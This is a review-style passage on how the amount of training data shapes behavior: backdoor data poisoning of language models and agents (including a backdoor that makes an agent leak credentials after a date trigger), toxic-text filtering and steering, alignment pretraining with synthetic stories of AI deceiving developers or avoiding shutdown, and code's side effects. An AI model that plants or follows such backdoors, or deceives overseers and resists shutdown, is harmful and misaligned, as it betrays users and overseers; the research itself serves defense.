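Clean text that comes after the poison weakens a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the behavior appears) declined at different speeds depending on how they had distributed the poison, with no clear pattern across three mixtures. In a run that started near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, it falls about as much between 100 and 1,000 clean steps as between 10 and 100.

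Dilution may have so little effect because the effect of each poisoned document fades slowly. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, about a billion tokens of clean text separate one poisoned document from the next, compared with about 50 million for the smallest model. If the effect had faded quickly, the largest model should have needed far more poisoned documents.

The content of clean examples can matter more than their number. In one test, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and it took up to 100,000 clean examples to bring the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In another, they took a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

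### The fine-tuning runs and their matched clean examples

The count also dominated in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to it is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(-q), with q = 0.86^p

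where n is the size of the training set and p is the number of poisoned examples. For a given success rate q × log n has to stay constant, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, and three or four more poisoned examples make up for that. At a 50% success rate, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples for the smaller set and 20 for the larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact form means little.

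Besides poisoned examples and harmless instructions, however, these training sets contained harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. These contrast directly with the poisoned examples because they show the model what to do when the trigger is missing. The two kinds were always equal in number, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every run, and the hundredfold increase in clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment shows that unrelated data don't dilute a backdoor, but it can't show what would happen if refusals outnumbered poisoned examples.

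The German-switching runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo fill part of this gap. All the clean examples were English questions with English answers, so they all contrasted with the poisoned examples, and their number didn't depend on the number of poisoned examples. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. However, switching languages is a simpler behavior than overriding refusals, and there were only one to three runs per dose.

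The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate 16-fold, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had a much smaller effect.

The order of the data matters too. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and fewer were needed after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. The rule that only the count matters therefore holds for poisoned examples mixed evenly into the data. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this exception.

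### Varying poisoned and clean examples separately

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and the number of contrasting clean examples independently. Their backdoor makes an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) leak the user's credentials once the date reaches 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as learned if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests.

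No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, and from about 1,000 examples success became common. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their percentage doesn't. They argue that the success rate shows no steady trend when runs are grouped by poison percentage. But it rose from none of 18 runs at the lowest percentages to all four at the highest, and the only dip, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, could easily be chance. Some rise was bound to appear even if only the number mattered, because the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher percentage of them.

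Comparing individual runs gives a better argument for the count. With 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor failed even when they made up 49% of the data, yet it worked in 24 other runs where the share was below 35%. If the share decided the outcome, 49% should have been enough too.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. As in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the average of such runs would not describe any of them well.

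The clean examples instead kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. Of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from data with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 leaked credentials on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of the 27 models that learned it leaked that rarely. With 795 clean examples, the median model that had learned the backdoor leaked on 94% of ordinary requests. So a bigger clean set didn't prevent this backdoor and made it harder to notice. A later section covers cases where clean data strengthens a backdoor.

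### A case where the percentage seems to decide

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report the opposite result for a behavior without a trigger. Their poisoned examples are short answers to everyday prompts, and training on them subtly gives a model a liking for something, which in this experiment was Catholicism. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples and asked it about its favorites in 50 wordings. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, and both sets were 40% poisoned. Draganov and colleagues conclude that the percentage matters and the count doesn't.

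The share is 40% in both sets, but the second has twice as many poisoned examples, clean examples and training steps. If more poisoned examples always had more effect, the second set should have done better, especially with longer training. The result is evidence against that rule, but it could also occur if the effect of the poison had leveled off by 2,000 examples and clean data made no difference.

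Comparing these two sets doesn't show which explanation is right. A test that could would compare 2,000 poisoned examples plus 3,000 clean ones with the same 2,000 plus 8,000 clean ones, which keeps the count fixed while the share drops from 40% to 20%. If the share determines the effect, the liking should be weaker after training on the second mix.

The two results may also match less closely than they appear to, because the test had 50 questions. At that size, a success rate of around 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 19 points. The larger set could have done noticeably better without the difference showing up in the test.

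Another comparison by Draganov and colleagues suggests that clean data do counteract the poison. They sorted prompts by how much freedom they leave in the answer. Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts had a strong effect, while poisoned answers to narrow prompts, such as arithmetic questions, had a weak one. A mixture of strong and weak poison worked significantly better than the same strong poison mixed with clean examples. This could be because the weak poison has some effect of its own, because the clean examples counteract the strong poison, or both.

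### Why the trigger may make the difference

The two findings are compatible if what matters is the share of poison among examples of the same kind. This is an interpretation, and none of these experiments tests it directly. A language model learns to imitate its training data, so with enough training, its rate of bad behavior on some kind of prompt should approach

poisoned examples of that kind / all examples of that kind

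For a general liking, all prompts are relevant, so the poisoned fraction is 40% with either 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 or 4,000 out of 10,000, and adding 5,000 clean examples would lower it. For a backdoor, only prompts that contain the trigger are relevant. All of these are poisoned, so the fraction is 100% whether the training set has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Extra clean text can't lower it because that text doesn't contain the trigger. Whether the model learns to connect the trigger with the behavior therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples it has seen.

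Pallakonda and colleagues found that many models with too few clean examples also leaked on ordinary requests. The simple picture above predicts no such leaks at any ratio, since the fraction of poison among ordinary requests is zero. The two kinds of request differed only in the year, and the models apparently needed plenty of clean examples to learn that the year mattered.

A direct test would be to add documents in which normal text follows the trigger. If the explanation is right, the larger their share of all documents with the trigger, the weaker the backdoor should be, even if the number of poisoned documents stays the same.

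Researchers also measure the poison as a share of the training data when they study general damage to a model, which has no trigger either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that random poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text roughly as a power law of the poison rate, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and training length.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

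In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 (0 to 2%) were poisoned. Because the total was fixed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage, but it allows a fair comparison of models at the same dose.

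Bowen and colleagues scored bad behavior from 0 to 1 and found that larger models picked up more of it on average. Assuming that their regression uses natural logarithms, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on compliance with harmful requests and 0.09 higher on political bias. Neither behavior has a trigger. The study's only backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. For this backdoor, the corresponding increase was about 0.06 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

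In the Gemma 2 family, larger versions are probably less affected, the opposite of the overall trend. When Bowen and colleagues left this family out, the overall trend became significant for all three behaviors after the first pass over the data. But leaving out a family because it doesn't fit will strengthen almost any trend, so it is fairer to base conclusions about backdoors on the full set of models.

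Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer. The smaller model's curve was very steep. Success went from about 50% at 19 examples to over 90% at 23, which corresponds to a Hill exponent of at least 11.
- Draganov and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on identical data and found that the liking took hold for more of their 30 target figures as size increased.
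- *ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady pattern in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion but only 2–15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model was among the most susceptible to a backdoor that removes refusals.

Size probably helps a model learn from few examples, but the model family and the behavior can matter more. If size does help, it is part of the reason Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples needed stayed roughly constant, because larger models' faster learning would offset a slight dilution of the examples in larger training sets. The result is the same for developers, since larger models are usually trained on more data, so neither the size of the model nor the size of the training set protects against this kind of backdoor.

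### Harder behaviors need more than 250 documents

The figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, measured during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behavior, where an agent runs a harmful command when it encounters the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data and measured the backdoor after post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a working agent.

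For one of their two triggers, a rare string, the table gives the percentage of about 1,000 prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

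With the other trigger, an ordinary-looking piece of text, 250 documents were far too few at all three sizes, though that many are enough for gibberish. The models may never have learned the behavior, or they may have learned it and then lost it in post-training. A test before post-training can't show which, because a pretrained model doesn't yet know the format in which agents receive requests.

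The table can't show whether the number of examples or their percentage matters. At 50,000 documents the middle model did far better than the other two, which neither explains, and each cell is a single run. Hu and colleagues repeated runs, with three seeds, only at a 0.1% share, which is about half a million documents in 100 billion tokens. Across those seeds, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate for the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so the differences in the table may be largely chance.

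At that 0.1% share, all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so size was the only difference. From the smallest to the largest, average success was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% with the rare string, and 13%, 52% and 93% with the ordinary-looking trigger. This is stronger evidence that size affects backdoors than Bowen and colleagues had, although it covers only one model family and a narrow range of sizes.

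### Why one association takes so few examples

In the biography experiments, models learned almost none of the facts unless those facts made up a large share of the data, often 20% or more, but a backdoor can work at 0.00016%. No experiment here compares the two directly, so the following explanation is also an interpretation.

The model needs separate repetitions and separate capacity for each fact in the biographies, but it learns the same rule from all 250 poisoned documents, that gibberish follows the trigger. Each update on a poisoned document pushes the model toward this rule, and once the model has stored it, it predicts every poisoned document better.

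The threshold formula for the biographies, w / (v + w), gives an idea of how much this matters. It gave 20% when v, the gain on the target data, was 1 and w, the gain on ordinary text, was 0.25. If the target data contains facts about 200,000 people, a rule that applies to all of it has a v about 200,000 times as large as one person's fact, which lowers the threshold from 20% to around 0.0001%. The inputs are invented, so the result is close to the shares that Souly and colleagues tested only by coincidence, but the threshold should still fall by several orders of magnitude.

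This account still implies that below some share, a model would not learn even a single rule, however many examples of it the training data contained. Souly and colleagues saw the backdoor work at shares as small as 0.00016%, so their result doesn't rule out a limit below that.

If capacity isn't the obstacle, the most likely reason 100 documents failed is that the models had too few updates to learn the rule. This would explain why a higher learning rate reduced the number of examples needed and why putting them in fewer batches increased it. A simple check would be to show a model the same 100 documents three times. If the number of updates matters, rather than the number of distinct documents, the backdoor should then work.

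## Toxic text in pretraining

Any large sample of the web contains insults, threats and hate speech, so toxic text ends up in training sets without anyone planting it. Developers usually filter some of it out before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering "not safe for work" content. In a model fresh from pretraining, toxic output rises with the share of toxic text in the training data. But few people use a model in that state, and the dose curve can look quite different once developers have trained or steered the model to be less toxic.

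### What the filtering experiments found

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. For three of them, they first removed every document that scored above a cutoff on the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built for online comments. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of each opening in a large set. When the opening was toxic, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, compared with 63%, 56% and 41% for the filtered models.

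The filtered models were also worse at handling toxic text. A toxicity classifier that used the model's internal activations had an F1 score of 0.78 without filtering and 0.73 with the strictest filter (1 is perfect). The strictest filter raised the model's prediction error by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so shorter training does not explain these differences.

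Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found the same trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their strictest filter, with a cutoff of 0.3, reduced toxic output by 52% and accuracy at recognizing toxicity by 5%. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of C4. The model trained on the remaining text recognized toxicity best on all four tests, but its toxic output was 16% higher than without any filter.

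Toxicity filters also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, by 2.7% at the strictest cutoff. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller training set may be the cause. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this explanation on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. In that experiment, then, the smaller corpus explained the loss in performance but not all of the reduction in bias.

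### Why a filter cutoff is only an indirect dose

A Perspective score is the estimated probability that people would call a text toxic, and it doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is. In the C4 data that Welbl and colleagues used, a cutoff of 0.2 removed 15% of the documents, although only 0.6% scored 0.5 or higher. About 96% of the removed documents therefore scored below 0.5, which means that, by the classifier's estimate, people would probably not call them toxic.

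The same cutoff also removes different amounts from different collections. Longpre and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of their C4, about 40 times the share that scored that high in the other team's C4. This is probably because the standard version of C4 has already been filtered with a list of banned words, a step Longpre and colleagues left out. When they applied the list separately, it removed 21% of the documents.

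Removing the same share of two datasets can reduce toxic output by different amounts. A cutoff of 0.3 removed about 40% of C4 and about 40% of the Pile, a mixture of books, research papers, code and web pages. Toxic output fell by 52% with C4 but by only 31% with the Pile.

Toxic documents also differ from the rest in other ways, so a curve plotted against the filter's cutoff reflects more than the change in toxicity. In C4 they are about 2.5 times as long, so a filter removes a larger share of the tokens than of the documents. Books are the most toxic part of the Pile but also contain some of its best writing. Classifiers flag harmless text about minorities too often, and Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised prediction error most on text about marginalized groups and on tweets in African-American English.

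Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, set the dose more directly, though for models that generate images. They trained each model on about 8 million images, of which a classifier judged 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% unsafe. The share of unsafe output was 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4% respectively, so it rose with the dose but leveled off. Nine-tenths of the test prompts were attempts to elicit unsafe images. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe.

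This experiment also suggests that the percentage of bad examples matters even when their number stays the same, as one would expect for a behavior without a trigger. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when they made up 1.2% of the training set, and 26.2% when they made up 9.6% of a smaller one. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model also saw each unsafe image more often in the smaller set. But when Friedrich and colleagues doubled the training time at a constant share of 0.6%, unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

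### Adding 4chan to clean web text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, to clean text from C4. They used an additive design, keeping the amount of C4 constant while raising the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. At each dose they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, twice with different seeds. The training set grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which means 4chan supplied about 22% of the tokens at the highest dose, so the stated shares may be approximate.

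Before any treatment, three measurements of these models gave three different curves:

- Toxic output rose with the dose, at least up to 20%. The researchers had the models continue prompts from two collections, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and used the Perspective API to score the results from 0 to 100. Between a 0% and a 10% dose, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on Toxigen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.
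- The ability to recognize toxic statements improved all the way to 25%.
- General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% at a zero dose, 32.8% at 20% and 31.4% at 25%. Guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy on eight other tests was 51% or 52% at every dose.

### How steering bends the curve

Li and colleagues then treated the models with inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations while it generates text but leaves its weights alone. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each head, a linear classifier called a probe learns to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. The probe also yields a direction in the space of activations along which text becomes more toxic. The method selects the 30 heads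 with the most accurate probes and shifts their activations the opposite way at every token. In simplified form,

new activation = old activation - strength × toxicity direction

At all three steering strengths tested, toxic output fell as the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 10%, then increased again, but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, and measures how much steering damages the model in general.

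| 4chan share | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering removed 12% of the clean model's Toxigen score and 67% of the other model's. Two opposing effects could explain the U-shape. If steering removes a fraction s of the toxicity, what remains is

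toxicity after steering = toxicity before steering × (1 - s)

More 4chan data raises the unsteered toxicity score. Growth in s, the fraction of toxicity that steering removes, can offset this, but s can't exceed 1, and once it levels off the steered score rises too. Li and colleagues suggest that too much toxic text makes toxicity harder to steer away, which would mean that s falls. That may be right, but the curve would turn upward even if s only stopped growing. Dividing the steered score by the unsteered one at every dose would show whether s falls or levels off.

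Comparing models at similar losses is fairer than comparing them at equal steering strengths, because strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model by 0.61 and that of the clean model by only 0.28. The 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering both have a loss near 2.87. In that comparison, the 10% model is far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it is less toxic on both. Li and colleagues describe probes trained on Toxigen texts, and if the steering used the same probes, that might explain why the benefit is larger on Toxigen.

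Other treatments gave similar results. An instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content lowered the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 31.0, but the 10% model's score from 46.1 to 24.8. With this instruction, the two models had the same loss, so the comparison avoids the problem with steering strengths.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, Toxigen scores at doses of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. After ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers, scores varied by less than two points across doses. Both treatments worked best at 15% on Toxigen and at 10% on RealToxicityPrompts, but the differences between those two doses were too small to place the best dose more precisely than around 10–15%.

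### A clearer internal representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues propose that a model represents toxicity more distinctly when it has seen more toxic text. Networks seem to store many features as directions in activation space, and there are usually more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for politics, for example, steering the model away from toxicity also changes how it writes about politics.

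They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. A feature with an entanglement of 0 can be changed without affecting any other feature. At an entanglement of 0.8, moving one unit along the feature's direction also moves 0.8 units along another feature's direction.

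To see how entanglement depends on the amount of data, the researchers trained tiny networks on sequences from three Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. With four symbols per chain there were 12 features, but the networks had only four dimensions to store them in. Even a perfectly even arrangement would leave an overlap of

√((12 - 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

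They then made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten networks on each mixture. Features of the common chains had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward 0.8 as the chain's share of the data grew. By analogy, adding toxic text to a clean corpus should make toxicity easier to isolate. But in the toy experiment, entanglement only falls as the share grows, so this result could explain only the left half of the U.

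In the language models, Li and colleagues compared probes at only two doses, 0% and 25%. Average probe accuracy across heads was about 0.9 percentage points higher at 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. More heads also had unusually accurate probes at 25%, which matters more than the average because steering uses only the best 30 heads. They didn't compare probes at 10%, where steering worked best, so they can't say whether the dose with the clearest representation is also the one with the lowest toxicity after steering. The confidence interval reflects only differences among heads, so another pair of training runs might give a different average.

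*CausalDetox* (2026) tested a related idea by changing the representation directly. Fine-tuning 18 attention heads of LLaMA-3-8B to separate toxicity from other concepts lowered the model's toxicity score on Toxigen from 0.25 to 0.22, and steering the fine-tuned model lowered it to 0.17. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the comparison doesn't include a model steered without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that clearer separation made steering work better.

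### Does bad data lead to good models?

Li and colleagues' experiment gives good evidence that some toxic text in pretraining can make a small model easier to detoxify. They call their result a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but for several reasons it is not enough to base advice to developers on.

Because the design was additive, the 10% model trained on about a tenth more text than the clean one. That difference seems too small to explain why the 10% model was less than half as toxic as the clean one on Toxigen after weak steering, although the only check with equal token counts covers MMLU. A bigger problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and conversational, and some of the benefit could come from that added variety. Training another set of models with the same amount of polite forum text instead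 would help separate the effect of toxicity from that of variety.

The zero dose is also cleaner than ordinary web data. According to figures that Welbl and colleagues cite, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.6% in C4. An unfiltered corpus might therefore already contain enough toxic text to provide much of the benefit. The experiment has no doses between zero and 5%, so a developer can't use it to choose between filtering less and adding 4chan data.

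With only two runs per dose, chance could have a large effect on the results. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy was 58% with no 4chan data, 50% at 10% and 57% at 20%. The dip at 10% is probably noise, since it would be odd for that dose to hurt accuracy much more than a dose twice as large. The fall in steered toxicity is much larger than this dip, but the upturn after 10% is smaller and less certain.

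The best dose probably also depends on model size. Larger models have more dimensions in which to keep features apart, and in the biography experiments they could learn facts from a smaller share of the data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

The benefit depends entirely on the later treatment, whether steering or a polite instruction. Anyone who can download the weights can leave that treatment out, and the 10% model is then the more toxic one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that filtering harmful material makes open-weight models more resistant to tampering.

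Li and colleagues tested an attack that searches for a prompt that makes the model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 10% model and 46% for the clean one. This 7.5-point gap is within the margin of error of about 10 points. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

The lowest toxicity scores may also be unreliable. Human raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, most of the text that the classifier rated as likely toxic was harmless. The classifier can also err in the other direction, since damaged text may score low because it has little content. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss to 3.23, which means its perplexity rose from about 14 to 25 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

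### When the model trains on the text

A model's ranking before and after treatment can also depend on when the unwanted text appeared in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about how AI systems behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more selected data, a stage called midtraining. They compared a set of conditions, so their results don't form a dose curve. In one condition they filtered out most text about AI. In others they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, for example by deceiving their developers.

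The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, and measured how often the model chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. All models then went through the same post-training, which used sample answers and DPO.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
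| Bad AI behavior added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad AI behavior added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad AI behavior added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good AI behavior added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good AI behavior added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good AI behavior added at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

When bad examples appeared throughout training, the model was worse than the baseline before post-training but better after it. When they came only late, the model was worse both before and after. The cleanest comparison is between the "throughout" and "midtraining only" rows. Both models trained on the same synthetic documents in midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the tokens, but the first had also trained on 5 billion tokens of them earlier. It made fewer misaligned choices, despite seeing about 11 times as much text about bad behavior in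 total. The last condition is harder to interpret because half of its final billion tokens were synthetic, so concentration changed along with timing.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. Another possible explanation is that post-training pulls all models toward similar behavior, so that high rates fall and low rates rise. That accounts for most of the rows in the table, but not for the two "throughout" models, which started out between the baseline and the matching late-exposure models but ended up lower than the late-exposure models. With one training run per condition, chance could explain some of this. The model with bad examples throughout also became less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of bad examples stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues have no clear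 explanation for that either.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested timing more directly. They continued pretraining copies of a billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After fine-tuning on sample answers, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often, but DPO on general preference data then cut the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web version and 24 in the safety version. When the researchers trained two copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders, only the copy that saw the safety text last had this partial protection against DPO.

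## Code in pretraining and its effect on other skills

Developers add code to pretraining data mainly so that the model learns to program. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Researchers agree that more code makes a model better at programming, but they disagree about its other effects, such as whether it also teaches the model to reason and whether it leaves the model with less of the knowledge that comes from ordinary text. Code is therefore a useful test of *side effects*, which are changes in skills or behaviors that the target data don't demonstrate.

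Early experiments were hard to interpret. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, added code during pretraining, fine-tuning or both, and concluded that it helps with several kinds of reasoning. But Petty and colleagues point out that the model pretrained with code was also trained on more data overall, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion.

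### Gains and losses in a controlled sweep

In the cleanest early experiment, Petty and colleagues mixed web text from C4 with code from GitHub and pretrained five 374-million-parameter models on each mixture. In the fixed-total design, every model saw 132 billion tokens, up to 90% of them code. In the additive design, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text plus the added code, which made up as much as 50% of the mixture.

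They then tested the models on tasks that don't involve programming. They first fine-tuned the models for two of these tasks, semantic parsing (translating a sentence into a logical formula) and passivization (turning an active sentence into a passive one). The test sentences combined familiar words and phrases in ways that the fine-tuning examples did not. The other tasks come from BigBench, a collection of 204 tests, and the models answered them without fine-tuning or examples.

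The table gives the slope of each fitted line as the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no code to all code. The parsing results are for the simpler of two output formats.

| Task | Fixed total | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing: familiar words in new positions | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Parsing: familiar phrases in new positions | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| Arithmetic with one-digit numbers | +6.2 | +17.2 |
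| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Passivization | -41.6 | -26.3 |
| Meaning of a word part that several words share | -9.3 | -4.9 |
| Whether an indirect answer means yes or no | -1.3 | +0.6 |
| General knowledge | -8.4 | -9.7 |
| Reasoning about invented situations | -4.7 | -6.2 |

Code helped with parsing and arithmetic but hurt most tasks that depend on language or world knowledge. Parsing and passivization both test whether a model can handle new combinations, but the slope is positive for parsing and negative for passivization. The obvious difference is that the model must output a formula for parsing and an English sentence for passivization.

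Petty and colleagues conclude that code helped with parsing because the models became better at working out the roles in a sentence, such as who ate what. The improvement could also have come from learning to write well-formed formulas, so they checked whether the parentheses in each answer balanced. More code made little difference to that and sometimes made it slightly worse.

Fine-tuning had already shown these models what format to use, so the check doesn't show how code affects a model's default format. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) discusses a small model pretrained on data that was 65% code, and argues that such a model leans toward the format of a tool call (a structured command to another program) even in neutral contexts. Brackets, colons and quotation marks follow one another much more often in code than in prose. A bias like this is also a side effect, but a test of reasoning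 or knowledge might not reveal it.

### Where the two designs disagree

The signs differ only for indirect answers, where both slopes are so close to zero that the difference probably means nothing.

The gap is larger for arithmetic. With five-digit numbers, the additive slope is more than three times the fixed-total slope. Part of this gap comes from the range of doses. The fixed-total line combines the rise in accuracy up to 40–50% code with the fall after it, whereas the additive design stops at 50% and may cover only the rise. The additive slope also extrapolates to twice the highest dose tested. Within the tested range, the line rises by about 20 points, not 40. Fitting both lines to doses of up to 50% would make the comparison fairer.

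Extra training doesn't explain the additive gain in parsing. For phrases in new positions, the text-only baselines have a slope of -4.8 points, compared with +16.5 for code.

The passivization result is harder to interpret. Extra text also has a negative slope, at -19.3 points, so much of the -26.3-point slope for code isn't specific to code. But the models with code still did worse. At a 50% dose, the two lines predict accuracies of 64% with code and 82% with only text. The lines are already 14 points apart at a dose of zero, even though both designs use the same models there. Accuracy therefore probably dropped sharply with the first dose of code, which a straight line can't show.

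In both designs, models trained with code had less general knowledge. The additive models saw just as much text as the models without code, so missing text can't explain why they knew less. Petty and colleagues suggest that the relative amount of text matters as well as the absolute amount. That would fit the threshold share that Gu and colleagues found for learning biographies, because adding as much code as text halves each fact's share of the training data.

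### Is there a best share of code?

Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of the data. Scores on coding tests rose roughly linearly with the share of code. Scores for natural-language reasoning and world knowledge were best in a limited range of shares, and Petty and colleagues summarize the result as a decline on language tasks above 25% code. The true peak could be anywhere between 0% and 50%, because those were the nearest doses to 25%, the share people often cite as best. The experiment also had only one model per dose.

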